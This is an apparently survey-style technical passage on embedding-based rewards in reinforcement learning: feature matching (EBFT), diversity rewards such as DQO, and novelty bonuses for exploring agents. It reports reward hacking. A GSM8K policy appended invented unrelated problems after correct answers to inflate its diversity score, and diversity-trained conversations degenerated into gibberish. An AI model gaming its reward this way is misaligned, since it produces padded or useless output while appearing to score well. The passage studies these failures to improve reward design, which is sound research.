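The printed rewards also suggest that this was not overoptimization in the usual sense. The eight rewards from the varied phase average 0.364, and the eight from the convergence period average 0.360. Judging by these two batches, the model lost its variety without earning a higher reward.

### Embedding distance in place of a verifier

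For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning* (Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues, 2026) replaces the verifier with a weighted distance between the embeddings of the generated answer and the correct one. On a reasoning task, the resulting policy matched one trained on ground-truth rewards.

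Earlier theory gives a reason to weight the distance. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, considered rewards of the form

r(ŷ, y) = −(ŷ − y)ᵀ U (ŷ − y)

where y is the reference output, ŷ is the policy's output and U is a matrix of weights. The policy also gets a bonus of λ times its entropy. They asked which U leads to the policy that gives real data the highest likelihood. For Gaussian data with covariance Σ, the solution is

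U = (λ/2) Σ⁻¹

so the best distance is a squared Mahalanobis distance. With this U, maximizing the reward plus the entropy bonus is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ p), the divergence that Kim and colleagues used for imitation.

The entropy bonus is essential because without it, the best policy always outputs the mean of the possible answers. An arithmetic problem has only one right answer, which is also the mean, so a distance reward should be relatively safe there. The success on one reasoning task is consistent with this, but it is little evidence about prompts with many good answers, where the mean may be a blend that nobody would write.

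### Attraction and repulsion

Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT) deals with the blend directly. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, introduced it in March 2026. For each prompt c, it compares the average embedding of the policy's completions ŷ with the average embedding of true completions y:

L_FM = average over c of ‖ E_π[φ(c, ŷ)] − E_p[φ(c, y)] ‖²

This is the feature-matching loss. It resembles the first half of the Fréchet distance, but it applies to every prompt separately.

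A training text contains only one true continuation of each prompt, so the second average, the mean embedding of true continuations, is unknown. Jelassi and colleagues use the embedding of that one continuation instead. On average, this increases the loss by the variance of the true embeddings. The policy can't affect that variance, so the gradient stays correct on average.

Write m for the average embedding of the policy's completions. For one reference completion y, the loss expands to

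‖m‖² − 2 m · φ(c, y) + ‖φ(c, y)‖²

The last term is fixed. Lowering the other two by reinforcement learning means giving each completion the reward

r(ŷ) = 2 φ(c, ŷ) · φ(c, y) − 2 φ(c, ŷ) · m

The first part pulls the policy toward the reference, and the second pushes it away from what it already tends to write. In practice, the policy writes four completions per prompt, and for each one, the average over the other three stands in for m. Diversity rewards also push a model's outputs apart, but they can do so without limit. Here, attraction and repulsion cancel for every possible completion once m equals the true average, so the policy cannot gain any more reward.

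### What EBFT does in practice

The encoder, called the feature network, is a frozen copy of the model from before training. EBFT takes the network's activations at the last token from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, scales each set to length 1 and joins them into one vector.

In the coding experiments, the policy starts from every eighth token of a training text and writes eight tokens, which the reward compares with the eight that follow in the original. In translation, it writes four. The policy has little room to game the reward because each piece is short, continues genuine text, and has the same length as its reference, which prevents padding.

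All the main experiments also use whitening, which turns out to change the reward a good deal. Jelassi and colleagues estimate the whitening matrix for each prompt from the policy's own four completions. Four completions span only four directions in a space of several thousand, and whitening within those directions makes the embeddings of any two different completions perpendicular. The repulsion between them is then zero, even if one is a close paraphrase of the other. For a completion that appears k times among the four, the repulsion is

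2 (1 − 1/k) / (1 − 1/4)

This gives 0 for a unique completion, 1.33 for a pair and 2 if all four are identical. The term therefore penalizes only exact duplicates.

Whitening alters the attraction too. If the four completions' embeddings are all different, each one's attraction is proportional to its weight in the weighted sum that best reconstructs the reference embedding. Normalization makes the squares of the four attractions add up to 4, however bad the completions are. The reward therefore ranks the four against each other without measuring how close any of them came to the reference. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the whitened version does not explicitly minimize any particular loss. They kept it because it worked, and removing whitening was one of the two most damaging changes they tried.

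Finally, EBFT can add ordinary supervised training to the mix:

L = L_FM + γ L_CE

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the policy gives to the true next token. Jelassi and colleagues tried γ = 0, 0.03 and 0.1.

### Results against supervised training and verifiers

The main coding experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B and 100,000 programming questions with solutions. The verifier-based policy earned its reward when its program passed all the tests. The table gives each method's best results. Accuracy is an average over three collections of programming problems. Lower is better in the last two columns.

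| Method | Correct with one deterministic attempt | At least one of 16 attempts correct | Feature-matching loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.361 | 0.338 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.315 | 0.289 |
| Verifier | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.442 | 0.774 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.258 | 0.207 |

EBFT did slightly better than training on the tests themselves, without running any tests. Programs either pass or fail, so this check doesn't depend on any encoder. The gains also held for larger models. On one collection, the 7-billion-parameter version went from about 55% to 69%.

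Cross-entropy provides a second check. EBFT lowered it to about 0.25, below the 0.289 of supervised fine-tuning, even with γ = 0, which leaves cross-entropy out of the training objective. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to whitening, because whitened feature matching approximates cross-entropy when the policy is already close to the data. That would explain why EBFT matched supervised fine-tuning, but not really how an approximation beat the method that optimizes cross-entropy directly.

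On raw code without questions or tests, where no verifier exists, EBFT solved 54.8% of problems and supervised fine-tuning 50.4%. The translation results were closer. EBFT scored 0.725 on COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality, compared with 0.717 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.697 for the model trained with BLEU as its verifier. BLEU only counts overlapping words, so these results don't show how EBFT compares with training on a real check of correctness. Some of the BLEU-trained model's translations ended in lists of other languages. Jelassi and colleagues describe no comparable fault in EBFT's outputs.

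These gains are expensive. One pass through the coding data took about 36 hours with EBFT and half an hour with supervised fine-tuning.

### Turning down the repulsion

Some users may want outputs closer to the reference even if those outputs are less varied. Jelassi and colleagues therefore multiplied the repulsion by a factor α and tried α = 1, 0.5 and 0. At α = 0 only attraction remains, as in the plain cosine reward.

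With γ = 0.1, cross-entropy fell about equally fast at all three repulsion strengths, and accuracy barely differed. Without the cross-entropy term, cross-entropy rose during training when repulsion was weaker but fell steadily at full repulsion. Weaker repulsion also made accuracy slightly worse, yet the feature-matching loss, measured with both terms at full strength, fell faster than before.

That is a mild case of overoptimization. The quantity EBFT was designed to lower kept falling, while an independent measure deteriorated and the programs got a little worse. No collapse followed, probably in part because whitening had already reduced the repulsion to a penalty on duplicates, so there was less repulsion to remove.

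### Two true completions and a blend

A small example shows what repulsion adds and where it stops helping. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely true completions, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose average is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose a third text, a blend of the two, has the embedding (0.71, 0.71), also of length 1.

Under attraction alone, the expected reward is 2 φ(ŷ) · (0.5, 0.5). Each true completion earns 1, while the blend earns 1.41, so the best policy produces only the blend. This is the mean-direction problem from retrieval systems, but within a single prompt.

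The full feature-matching loss corrects this. A policy that writes each true completion half the time has exactly the right average, so its loss is 0. A policy that writes only the blend has a loss of

(0.707 − 0.5)² + (0.707 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.086

Now add a fourth text, some irrelevant string with the embedding (−0.71, −0.71). A policy that writes the blend 85.4% of the time and the irrelevant string 14.6% of the time has the average

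(0.854 − 0.146) × (0.707, 0.707) ≈ (0.5, 0.5)

Its loss is also 0, although it never writes a true completion.

Training can even push the policy toward this counterfeit. If the policy has collapsed onto the blend, then m = (0.707, 0.707), and the expected reward for any completion is 2 φ(ŷ) · (0.5 − 0.707, 0.5 − 0.707). This is −0.59 for the blend, −0.41 for each true completion and +0.59 for the irrelevant string. The repulsion term most strongly penalizes what the policy writes now, so it favours the completions farthest from that in embedding space. The direction the policy moves depends on which completions it samples. This is a good reason to start from a pretrained model, which often writes true completions and rarely writes irrelevant strings.

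With a third coordinate, false completions can match the average and spread of true ones even if real embeddings crowd into a narrow cone and no text lies opposite the blend. Let the true completions be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the false ones (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71). All four have length 1, and the two pairs have the same average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the same distance between their members. Repulsion rules out a policy that writes only one thing when the true completions vary, but it doesn't distinguish true variety from false variety with the same average.

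### Whether rich features can be fooled

Jelassi and colleagues argue that with a sufficiently expressive feature map, the loss "cannot be fooled by a model that matches some statistics while diverging elsewhere." They define such a map as one for which matching average embeddings implies matching distributions, a condition that nearly restates the conclusion. The condition fails in the two-completion example. For a real feature network, they only hypothesize that their high-dimensional features come close to meeting it.

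Taken literally, the condition can't hold. A vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens allows around 10^41 completions of eight tokens, each with its own probability, but the average embedding for each prompt contains only a few thousand numbers. As long as every completion has some chance of occurring, as it does in a language model, infinitely many other distributions have the same average embedding. Ruling them all out would require an embedding with about as many dimensions as there are completions.

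The condition might still hold approximately for the policies that training can reach. The falling cross-entropy at γ = 0 and the programming tests support this. The gains in feature matching also extended to completions much longer than eight tokens.

Other results count against it. With weakened repulsion, ordinary training improved the feature-matching loss but worsened cross-entropy. The reverse happened in translation, where supervised fine-tuning lowered cross-entropy from 1.870 to 1.782 but raised the feature-matching loss from 0.637 to 0.690. Neither result is a strict counterexample, because none of these policies had matched the average embeddings exactly. But the two measures would probably agree more often if the features came very close to satisfying the condition.

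A feature network with random weights did only modestly worse than the pretrained one, and a network with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the original with 1.5 billion. The smaller network's features may already have been rich enough, or something other than richness may have limited the results. The success of random weights suggests that much of the benefit came from telling different strings apart rather than from representing their meaning.

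The room for counterfeits also depends on the prompt. If a prompt has only one true completion, the loss is quite safe, because zero loss requires every completion to have the reference's embedding. This is because each part of the embedding has length 1, and an average of vectors of length 1 has length 1 only if they are all the same. Code prompts come close to having one true completion. A cross-entropy of 0.207 corresponds to a typical probability of 81% for the true next token, so the next few tokens are often nearly determined. For EBFT's translation model, that probability was about 19%. Stories and essays leave the continuation more open than code does, and EBFT has not been tested on them.

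The cross-entropy term closes the loophole. In the two-completion example, the counterfeit policy gives the true completions zero probability, so its cross-entropy is infinite. Even if it wrote each of them 1% of the time, its cross-entropy would be 4.6 instead of the ideal 0.7, which would add 0.39 to the loss with γ = 0.1. For any γ above zero, only the true distribution minimizes the combined loss, whatever the features are. But this guarantee comes from supervised training on the reference tokens, not from the embeddings.

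Nobody has reported an exploit of EBFT, which is some evidence that exploits are hard to reach by ordinary training with short pieces of code, a low learning rate and a good starting model. It is much weaker evidence that none exist, because the experiments did not search for bad completions with high rewards. That kind of search revealed Fréchet hacking against a frozen encoder whose training results had also looked good. A harder test of EBFT would set γ to zero, let the policy write whole essays, and recompute the feature-matching loss with an unrelated network.

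## Language models rewarded for differing from one another

EBFT stops rewarding a model for pushing its answers apart once their average embedding matches that of the reference text, but a diversity reward has no such stopping point.

Researchers want such a reward because ordinary reinforcement learning makes models repetitive. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a quality reward alone and then asked it 100 times to recommend a city to visit. It chose Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), adds a diversity reward to the quality reward. How well it works depends heavily on the formula for diversity.

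### Average distance

The obvious formula is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers. For k embeddings of length 1, it simplifies to

D = (k² − ‖z₁ + … + z_k‖²) / (k(k − 1))

The answers affect the score only through the sum of their embeddings, and any group whose embeddings sum to zero gets the maximum, which is 1.33 for four answers. Two copies of one answer and two copies of another with the opposite embedding reach this maximum, while four different answers with embeddings at right angles to one another score only 1.

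*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described this problem for groups of simulated agents. Moving clusters of agents apart can raise the average distance between agents without limit, even if the agents within each cluster behave alike.

The four-answer example is extreme because text embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, but duplicating answers can raise the reward even when they don't. When four answers form two clusters of two duplicates each, four of the six distances are between the clusters and the other two are zero, so the average is two thirds of the distance between the clusters. Two clusters therefore score higher than four distinct answers whenever the clusters are more than 1.5 times as far apart as the distinct answers are on average.

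### Volume

DQO instead uses the determinant of a similarity matrix L, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the embeddings of answers i and j. This determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. For two answers with cosine c, it is 1 − c², which is 0 for duplicates and 1 for answers at right angles. In a larger group, a single pair of duplicates flattens the shape and makes the determinant 0.

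Training uses the logarithm of the determinant, which falls without limit as the volume approaches zero. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix I before taking the determinant. For four answers, the measures compare as follows:

| Arrangement of the four embeddings | Average distance | det(L) | det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Two opposite pairs of duplicates | 1.33 | 0 | 5 |
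| Corners of a regular tetrahedron | 1.33 | 0 | 12.7 |
| All at right angles | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Average distance gives the two pairs of duplicates the same score as the tetrahedron, in which all four answers differ. The plain determinant gives the tetrahedron a zero, because four vectors in three dimensions have no four-dimensional volume. Adding the identity matrix before taking the determinant fixes this. The determinant still gives two pairs of duplicates pointing in opposite directions the same score as four identical answers, but this matters little because opposites are rare in text.

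The full DQO objective is

maximize E[ Σᵢ r(x, yᵢ) + α log det(L + I) ]

minus a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model. Here r is the quality reward, and α sets the weight of diversity.

Every output in a group shares the same diversity term, so the term would cancel out when training subtracts the group's average reward. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* and give each output its own credit instead. When diversity is measured by average distance, an output's credit is its mean distance to the other outputs in the group. For DQO, the credit is the log determinant of the whole group minus that of the group without the output.

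### Which formula works better

In the city experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one model with each formula and sampled each 100 times:

| Reward | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

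The model rewarded for average distance mostly recommended two cities, as the geometry predicts. The model rewarded with the determinant recommended eleven, but the top three made up 86% of its recommendations. Two random recommendations named different cities about 6% of the time with the quality reward alone, 62% with average distance and 71% with the determinant, so by this measure most of the gain came from having any diversity reward at all.

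Fu and colleagues compared two diversity rewards, average distance and the determinant, and neither was clearly better. They trained a language model to do household chores in a text-based game, and measured diversity on chosen features of its behaviour instead of a text encoder's embeddings. Without a diversity reward, the model completed 91.6% of its tasks. When the features described the kinds of action it took, success fell to 86.8% with average distance but stayed at 91.6% with the determinant. When the features described the places it visited, success was 90.5% with average distance and 87.8% with the determinant.

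All four versions made the model's successful attempts more varied, and the variety was useful. On tasks with more than one solution, the diversity-trained model did 8.3 percentage points better than the original when users restricted where it could go, and 7.5 points better when something in the environment stopped working. Because the features recorded what the model did, it could not raise this reward with odd wording, but someone has to choose such features for every task.

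DQO worked reasonably well on ordinary tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, its accuracy on a single attempt was 76.3%, compared with 76.8% for the quality reward alone. The chance that at least one of ten attempts was correct rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. A simpler method that rewards unpredictable word choice raised that chance to 92.6%, but unlike DQO, it lowered quality on Dolly, a set of general instructions.

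Chen and colleagues also asked people to compare the variety of answers to 18 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores favoured DQO. The average score was 0.66, and no prompt scored below 0.5. Although the study was small, this is good evidence that the embeddings captured differences readers notice.

### How much diversity is worth

The identity matrix looks like a numerical convenience, but its weight largely determines how much quality the policy will give up for diversity. With the full identity matrix, going from four identical answers to four at right angles raises the log determinant by ln(16/5), or 1.16. Multiplying the identity matrix by a smaller weight increases this gain, because the determinant for identical answers falls much closer to zero. Chen and colleagues tried three weights on Dolly with α = 1:

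| Weight of the identity matrix | Largest gain from diversity | Distinct four-word sequences | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 69% | 6.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 83% | 6.72 |
| 0.1 | 5.88 | 96% | 3.44 |

At a weight of 0.1, the answers shared almost no phrases and their quality fell sharply, to 3.44. The paper gives two different quality scores for the setting in the first row, the one listed there and 5.92 elsewhere, but both are far above 3.44.

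The scale of the rewards suggests why the collapse was so abrupt. Chen and colleagues divide each quality reward by roughly the highest value it reaches, so four excellent answers earn about 4 in total. A policy that gives up all its quality for diversity therefore loses reward overall when diversity is worth at most 2.20, but gains when the maximum is 5.88. Halving α at the same weight lowers the maximum to 2.94, and quality recovered to 6.04.

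This explanation is incomplete. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.3% with the identity matrix weighted at 0.1 and α = 1. It did not fall with the full identity matrix and α = 5, although diversity was worth about as much, 5.8. The difference may lie in how much the reward rises for small changes. Lowering the cosine between four near-identical answers from 1 to 0.9 adds 2.0 to the reward with the weak identity matrix, but only 1.1 with the full one at α = 5. Correct solutions to the same problem tend to be near-identical, so the weak identity matrix strongly rewards the policy for making them differ somehow.

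### Extra problems after the answer

Chen and colleagues originally rewarded the GSM8K policy for a correct final answer and for diversity. The policy learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. When asked how many coins Gretchen had, it worked out the correct total, 110, and then went on to an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

Only the final answer counted toward correctness, so the policy could write anything after it without losing reward. The encoder embedded the whole response, so the extra text did count toward diversity. Correct solutions to the same problem look much alike, but the policy could make four of them look different by ending each with a different random problem.

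They then tried multiplying the diversity reward by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The policy switched to writing extra problems that resembled the prompt. In one response, after correctly adding up the time a man called Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, it invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

This correction was too weak. Suppose three of four sibling responses contain the same clean solution, and the fourth adds enough unrelated text to turn its embedding 45 degrees away from theirs. Under DQO's formula, the padded answer gets a diversity credit of 0.49 and each clean one gets 0.26. If the padding also turns the embedding 45 degrees away from the prompt, multiplying by prompt similarity lowers the padded answer's credit to 0.34, which is still more than the clean answers get.

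Chen and colleagues removed the behaviour by replacing the check of the final answer with a reward model, a network trained to judge quality, which scored the entire response. They list this as a limitation because many reasoning tasks rely on checking final answers. The replacement also makes the result depend on how well the reward model recognizes bad text.

### Paying for diversity only among good answers

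Another approach withholds the diversity reward from bad answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that on hard problems, diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness. Its method therefore caps the diversity reward and gives it only to correct solutions. This would not have stopped the policy from adding problems about Bobby's dog, because its answer about Bobby's breaks was correct.

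The condition has to cover everything the encoder reads. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to rewrite worked solutions in a style closer to what another model would naturally produce, so that fine-tuning that model on them would do less damage to its other abilities. The policy wrote ten versions for each problem. A simple program checked the final answer, and a language model then checked the reasoning. Versions that failed either check got no reward. The rest could earn a diversity reward for raising the average distance among the versions that passed.

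With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, this produced an average mathematics score of 21.1, compared with 20.2 without the diversity reward. When Wang and colleagues replaced the strict condition with a softer one, the score fell to 19.5 and fewer versions passed the checks. The gain from diversity is modest, but it came from average distance, the formula that does worse in the city experiment. Clustering matters less here because every version that passed would be a usable solution even if the versions formed two clusters, and the training set needs only one solution per problem.

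*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) has the policy answer each prompt in six numbered roles. An answer's diversity reward is its distance to the nearest of the other five. If the answers form two clusters of duplicates, they earn no diversity reward because each has a copy at distance zero. One strange answer also can't raise the rewards of the other answers. Only answers above a quality threshold qualify for the diversity reward. The threshold is set for each prompt using a reward model's scores for five answers from the untrained model. Answers are also penalized for excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting.

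The method is named after a test in which the trained model gave 40 different answers when asked 100 times for a shade of blue, compared with 18 for the original model. The average score on seven tests of general ability also rose by 10.3 percentage points. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best competing method, but the shades of blue are better evidence of variety because they can be counted without an encoder.

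### Rewarding displacement without rewarding quality

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried a diversity reward with no quality term in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They let three copies of a language model talk to one another for hundreds of rounds, with no topic or task. The conversations kept adding new words but soon stopped moving in embedding space, and separate conversations stayed fairly close together. The researchers tried thirteen kinds of intervention to make the conversations more varied, including different prompts, mixed groups of models and reinforcement learning.

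For the reinforcement learning, they used Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. At each turn it wrote six candidate replies, and each reply received the reward

r = 0.7 log(1 − s_recent + ε) + 0.3 log(1 − s_anchor + ε)

Here s_recent is the reply's similarity to the previous two rounds and to what the other copies are writing in the current round, and s_anchor is its similarity to the first three rounds. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. The comparison with earlier rounds makes the reward partly a novelty bonus. The only constraint holding the policy to normal language was a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1.

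Kong and colleagues ran this three times for 200 rounds each and compared the results with untrained Qwen-7B. The average distance between separate conversations rose by 0.26, and no other intervention raised it significantly. The distance from the start of each conversation rose by 0.40. But when they measured from the second block of ten rounds instead of the first, the rise was only 0.09 and no longer significant, because the policy had shifted once early on and then mostly stayed in place.

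The conversations had turned into gibberish. Two of the transcripts revolve around the phrase "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of code and stray words. The third keeps repeating "mathematical". The conversations were far apart because each had settled on different gibberish. The reward was not based on comparisons between separate conversations, so this distance was a by-product of each policy moving away from its own starting point.

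Three runs are very few for a significance test, and the measured distances don't show whether the gibberish earned more reward than ordinary conversation. Repeating the same phrases should score badly on similarity to recent rounds, so training may have partly broken down. Either way, the KL penalty at this strength did not keep the language coherent.

The researchers had checked their distance measure by having two language models rate the similarity in meaning of 200 pairs of conversation excerpts without seeing the distances. The models' ratings correlated with embedding distance at −0.86 and −0.72. But all the excerpts came from ordinary conversations produced without optimization, so the check supported the measure only for normal text, not for the text that optimization produced. A held-out encoder might not have helped either, because nonsense about "next steps" is unlike normal conversation,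 and any encoder could place it far away.

### Gibberish in one place and gibberish that spreads

One of the other interventions also produced gibberish, with the opposite effect on the distances. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. At 0 it always picks the likeliest one, and at 2 it often picks very unlikely ones. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the number of different words grew 36-fold for the model Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini. The transcripts filled with word fragments from many languages. Yet these were the changes in embedding distance:

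| Model | Within conversations | Between conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.15 to 0.02 | 0.45 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.11 to 0.03 | 0.27 to 0.04 |

The effect varied by model, and moderate temperatures generally gave the most movement within conversations. But for these two models, the most random text was by far the least diverse in embedding space.

Averaging may explain the difference between the two kinds of gibberish. If the encoder roughly averages token vectors, the average of 2,000 tokens picked independently at random is only about 1/√2000, or 2%, as far from the overall mean as a single token is, so all long passages of random tokens land in nearly the same place. Repeated tokens, like the padding in the Kaggle contest, pull the average toward their own vectors, so passages that repeat different words land in different places.

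A diversity reward would therefore discourage long random gibberish and favour repetitive gibberish, as long as each answer repeats something different. Counting distinct words gives the opposite ranking, because the vocabulary of the reinforcement-learning conversations levelled off early while that of the high-temperature ones grew rapidly. A designer who tracks both vocabulary and embedding distance can catch either kind of gibberish, since each does badly on one of the two measures. The extra mathematics problems on GSM8K would pass both checks, because they are varied, coherent text unrelated to the question.

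## Agents and models rewarded for reaching unfamiliar regions

Novelty bonuses reward a policy for doing things unlike what it has done before. Researchers developed them for simulated agents, which may have to act for a long time before they earn any task reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to complete a long series of specific moves before scoring. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, note that an agent exploring at random in such games never finds a reward to learn from. A novelty bonus gives the agent a training signal until it reaches a task reward.

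### A bonus derived from entropy

An agent that explores well spreads its visits over many different states, and entropy measures that spread. For n visited states with embeddings z₁ to zₙ, an estimate of the entropy is the average of −log p̂(zᵢ). Substituting the k-nearest-neighbour density gives

H ≈ (d/n) Σᵢ log rᵢ + constant

where rᵢ is the distance from state i to its k-th nearest neighbour and d is the number of dimensions. The sum has one term per state, so each state can earn its own term as a reward:

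1. Embed the state that the agent has just reached.
2. Measure the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbour in a memory of earlier states.
3. Give the agent a reward of log r, and add the state to the memory.

The logarithm favours even coverage. Four states with neighbour distances of 1, 1, 1 and 9 have the same total distance as four states with distances of 3 each, but the logarithms add up to 2.2 for the uneven set and 4.4 for the even one.

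Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, built an early method of this kind, called APT, for agents that see only images. To make the estimate more stable, they average over all k neighbours:

reward = log( 1 + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖^d )

Their embeddings have 15 dimensions, so the exponent is 15. As printed, the formula gives a reward of 10.4 if all the neighbours are at distance 2 but only 0.00003 if they are at distance 0.5, so it barely rewards small novelties. Aubret and colleagues summarize such methods with a version that has no exponent, which gives 1.10 and 0.41 for the same distances.

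Liu and Abbeel trained their APT agents on Atari video games for 250 million steps without showing them the score, then for 100,000 steps (less than two hours of play) with it. On a scale where random play is 0% and an expert human is 100%, APT's median over 57 games was 33%, compared with 7% for the best earlier method that also trained without rewards in the first phase. APT's mean was lower, at 48% against 102%, because the earlier method did better in games that give frequent rewards. In two games, *Asterix* and *Chopper Command*, APT scored below random play.

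APT trains its encoder during exploration to place two slightly altered copies of an image close together and different images far apart. On a subset of 26 games, replacing this encoder with a frozen, random-weight encoder lowered the median score from 48% to 33%. Measuring distances to random stored states instead of the nearest ones lowered it to 21%.

APT looks for neighbours in a random sample of stored states. A newly discovered region has few states in that sample, so the measured distances there can be too large. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Proto-RL, a method that learns 512 reference points spread through the embedding space and keeps four stored states for each. Its bonus is derived from the entropy formula but uses the distance itself instead of its logarithm.

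On eight simulated control tasks, Proto-RL explored for 500,000 steps without a task reward and then trained for 500,000 steps with one. It beat APT on all eight tasks, and on six of them it also beat an agent that had received the task reward for the full million steps. Keeping a small exploration bonus in the second phase helped most on tasks with rare rewards.

### The noisy television

Suppose a maze contains a television that shows random static. Every frame is new, so an agent with a novelty bonus can earn more by watching the screen than by exploring the maze. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise already present somewhere in the environment from noise that the agent triggers with an action, such as pressing a button on a remote control.

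The corridor loses its bonus long before the television does, because it takes far more frames of static to fill the memory densely enough that new frames no longer look new. When n stored points fill a region of d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks only as n^(−1/d). In a corridor, which has one dimension, doubling the number of visits halves the distance. If static varies in all 15 dimensions of an embedding, halving the distance takes about 33,000 (2^15) times as many frames.

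The encoder determines which kind of noise is worst. Pixel static may embed in nearly the same place every time, as long passages of random words do, while random photographs should embed far apart. Hou and colleagues' maze results fit this guess, since the competing methods' performance dropped most when the noise was photographs. But the agent also triggered that noise itself, which may have mattered more.

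Other exploration rewards have similar traps. Aubret and colleagues describe agents that were rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation and stopped to watch random noise because they could never predict it. Agents can also get stuck without randomness. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent rewarded for the variety of its possible next states may stay in a small area where it can switch between many of them.

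### Rewarding improvement in prediction

Hou and colleagues give up on distance and reward learning progress instead. One network predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A second network estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the latest update. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log E

where E is the current mean squared error and g(o, a) is the second network's estimate of the earlier log error. If the error in a new room falls from 0.04 to 0.02, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. For static, the error might be 0.25 both before and after the update, so the reward is zero. It is also zero in a familiar room where the predictions have stopped improving.

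Under simplifying assumptions, Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is at least proportional to the information the network has gained, and that it is zero exactly when the gain is zero. This is only a lower bound on the reward, so a large reward could still accompany a small gain. The logarithm can have this effect, because an improvement from 0.0004 to 0.0002 earns 0.69, the same as any other halving.

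The simplest test used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. EDT, a nearest-neighbour bonus that measures the distance to the closest state in memory, kept giving more reward for the random digits.

In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, EDT had the highest count without noise, at 1,276 places, about seven more than learning progress. Learning progress had the highest count in both noisy versions: 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph.

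Hou and colleagues also tested exploration methods on a task in which a small car has to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an extra action that froze the car and produced random observations. The table shows how much of the range of possible positions and speeds each of five methods covered. Ensemble disagreement rewards states where the predictions of several networks differ. Random network distillation trains one network to copy another whose random weights never change, and rewards states where the copy is still poor. Controllable-feature curiosity rewards prediction errors only in features that help identify the agent's actions.

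| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Nearest neighbour (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Controllable-feature curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least, but its lead over ensemble disagreement under noise is uncertain because Hou and colleagues ran each method five times, and the standard deviation for learning progress was 14.6 points. A plausible cause of the collapse in the last row is that such features do not filter out noise that the agent's own actions produce, as Aubret and colleagues warn.

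Learning progress had the highest score in four of six cases, which covered three Atari games, each with and without noise. The best method on ordinary *Space Invaders* lost its entire score when Hou and colleagues added noise, while learning progress lost 3.9%.

Rewarding improvement in prediction avoids the trap when nothing about the noise is learnable. A television showing thousands of real films would be harder to handle, because predictions could keep improving for a very long time without helping the agent through the maze. In the maze and car tests without noise, agents given a distance-based bonus explored at least as well as those rewarded for improvement.

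### Rescaling a bonus that should fade

A novelty bonus should shrink as the world becomes familiar, so that the task reward gradually takes over. Rescaling the bonus can stop it from shrinking. In APT, Liu and Abbeel divide the bonus by a running average of itself to keep rewards on a consistent scale. Suppose two places, visited equally often, give bonuses of 2 and 1 at first, and 0.02 and 0.01 much later. After the division, the bonuses are 1.33 and 0.67 both times. This does little harm in APT, which has no task reward during exploration and drops the bonus afterwards. If a designer added the rescaled bonus to a task reward, the bonus would keep its full weight however little was left to discover.

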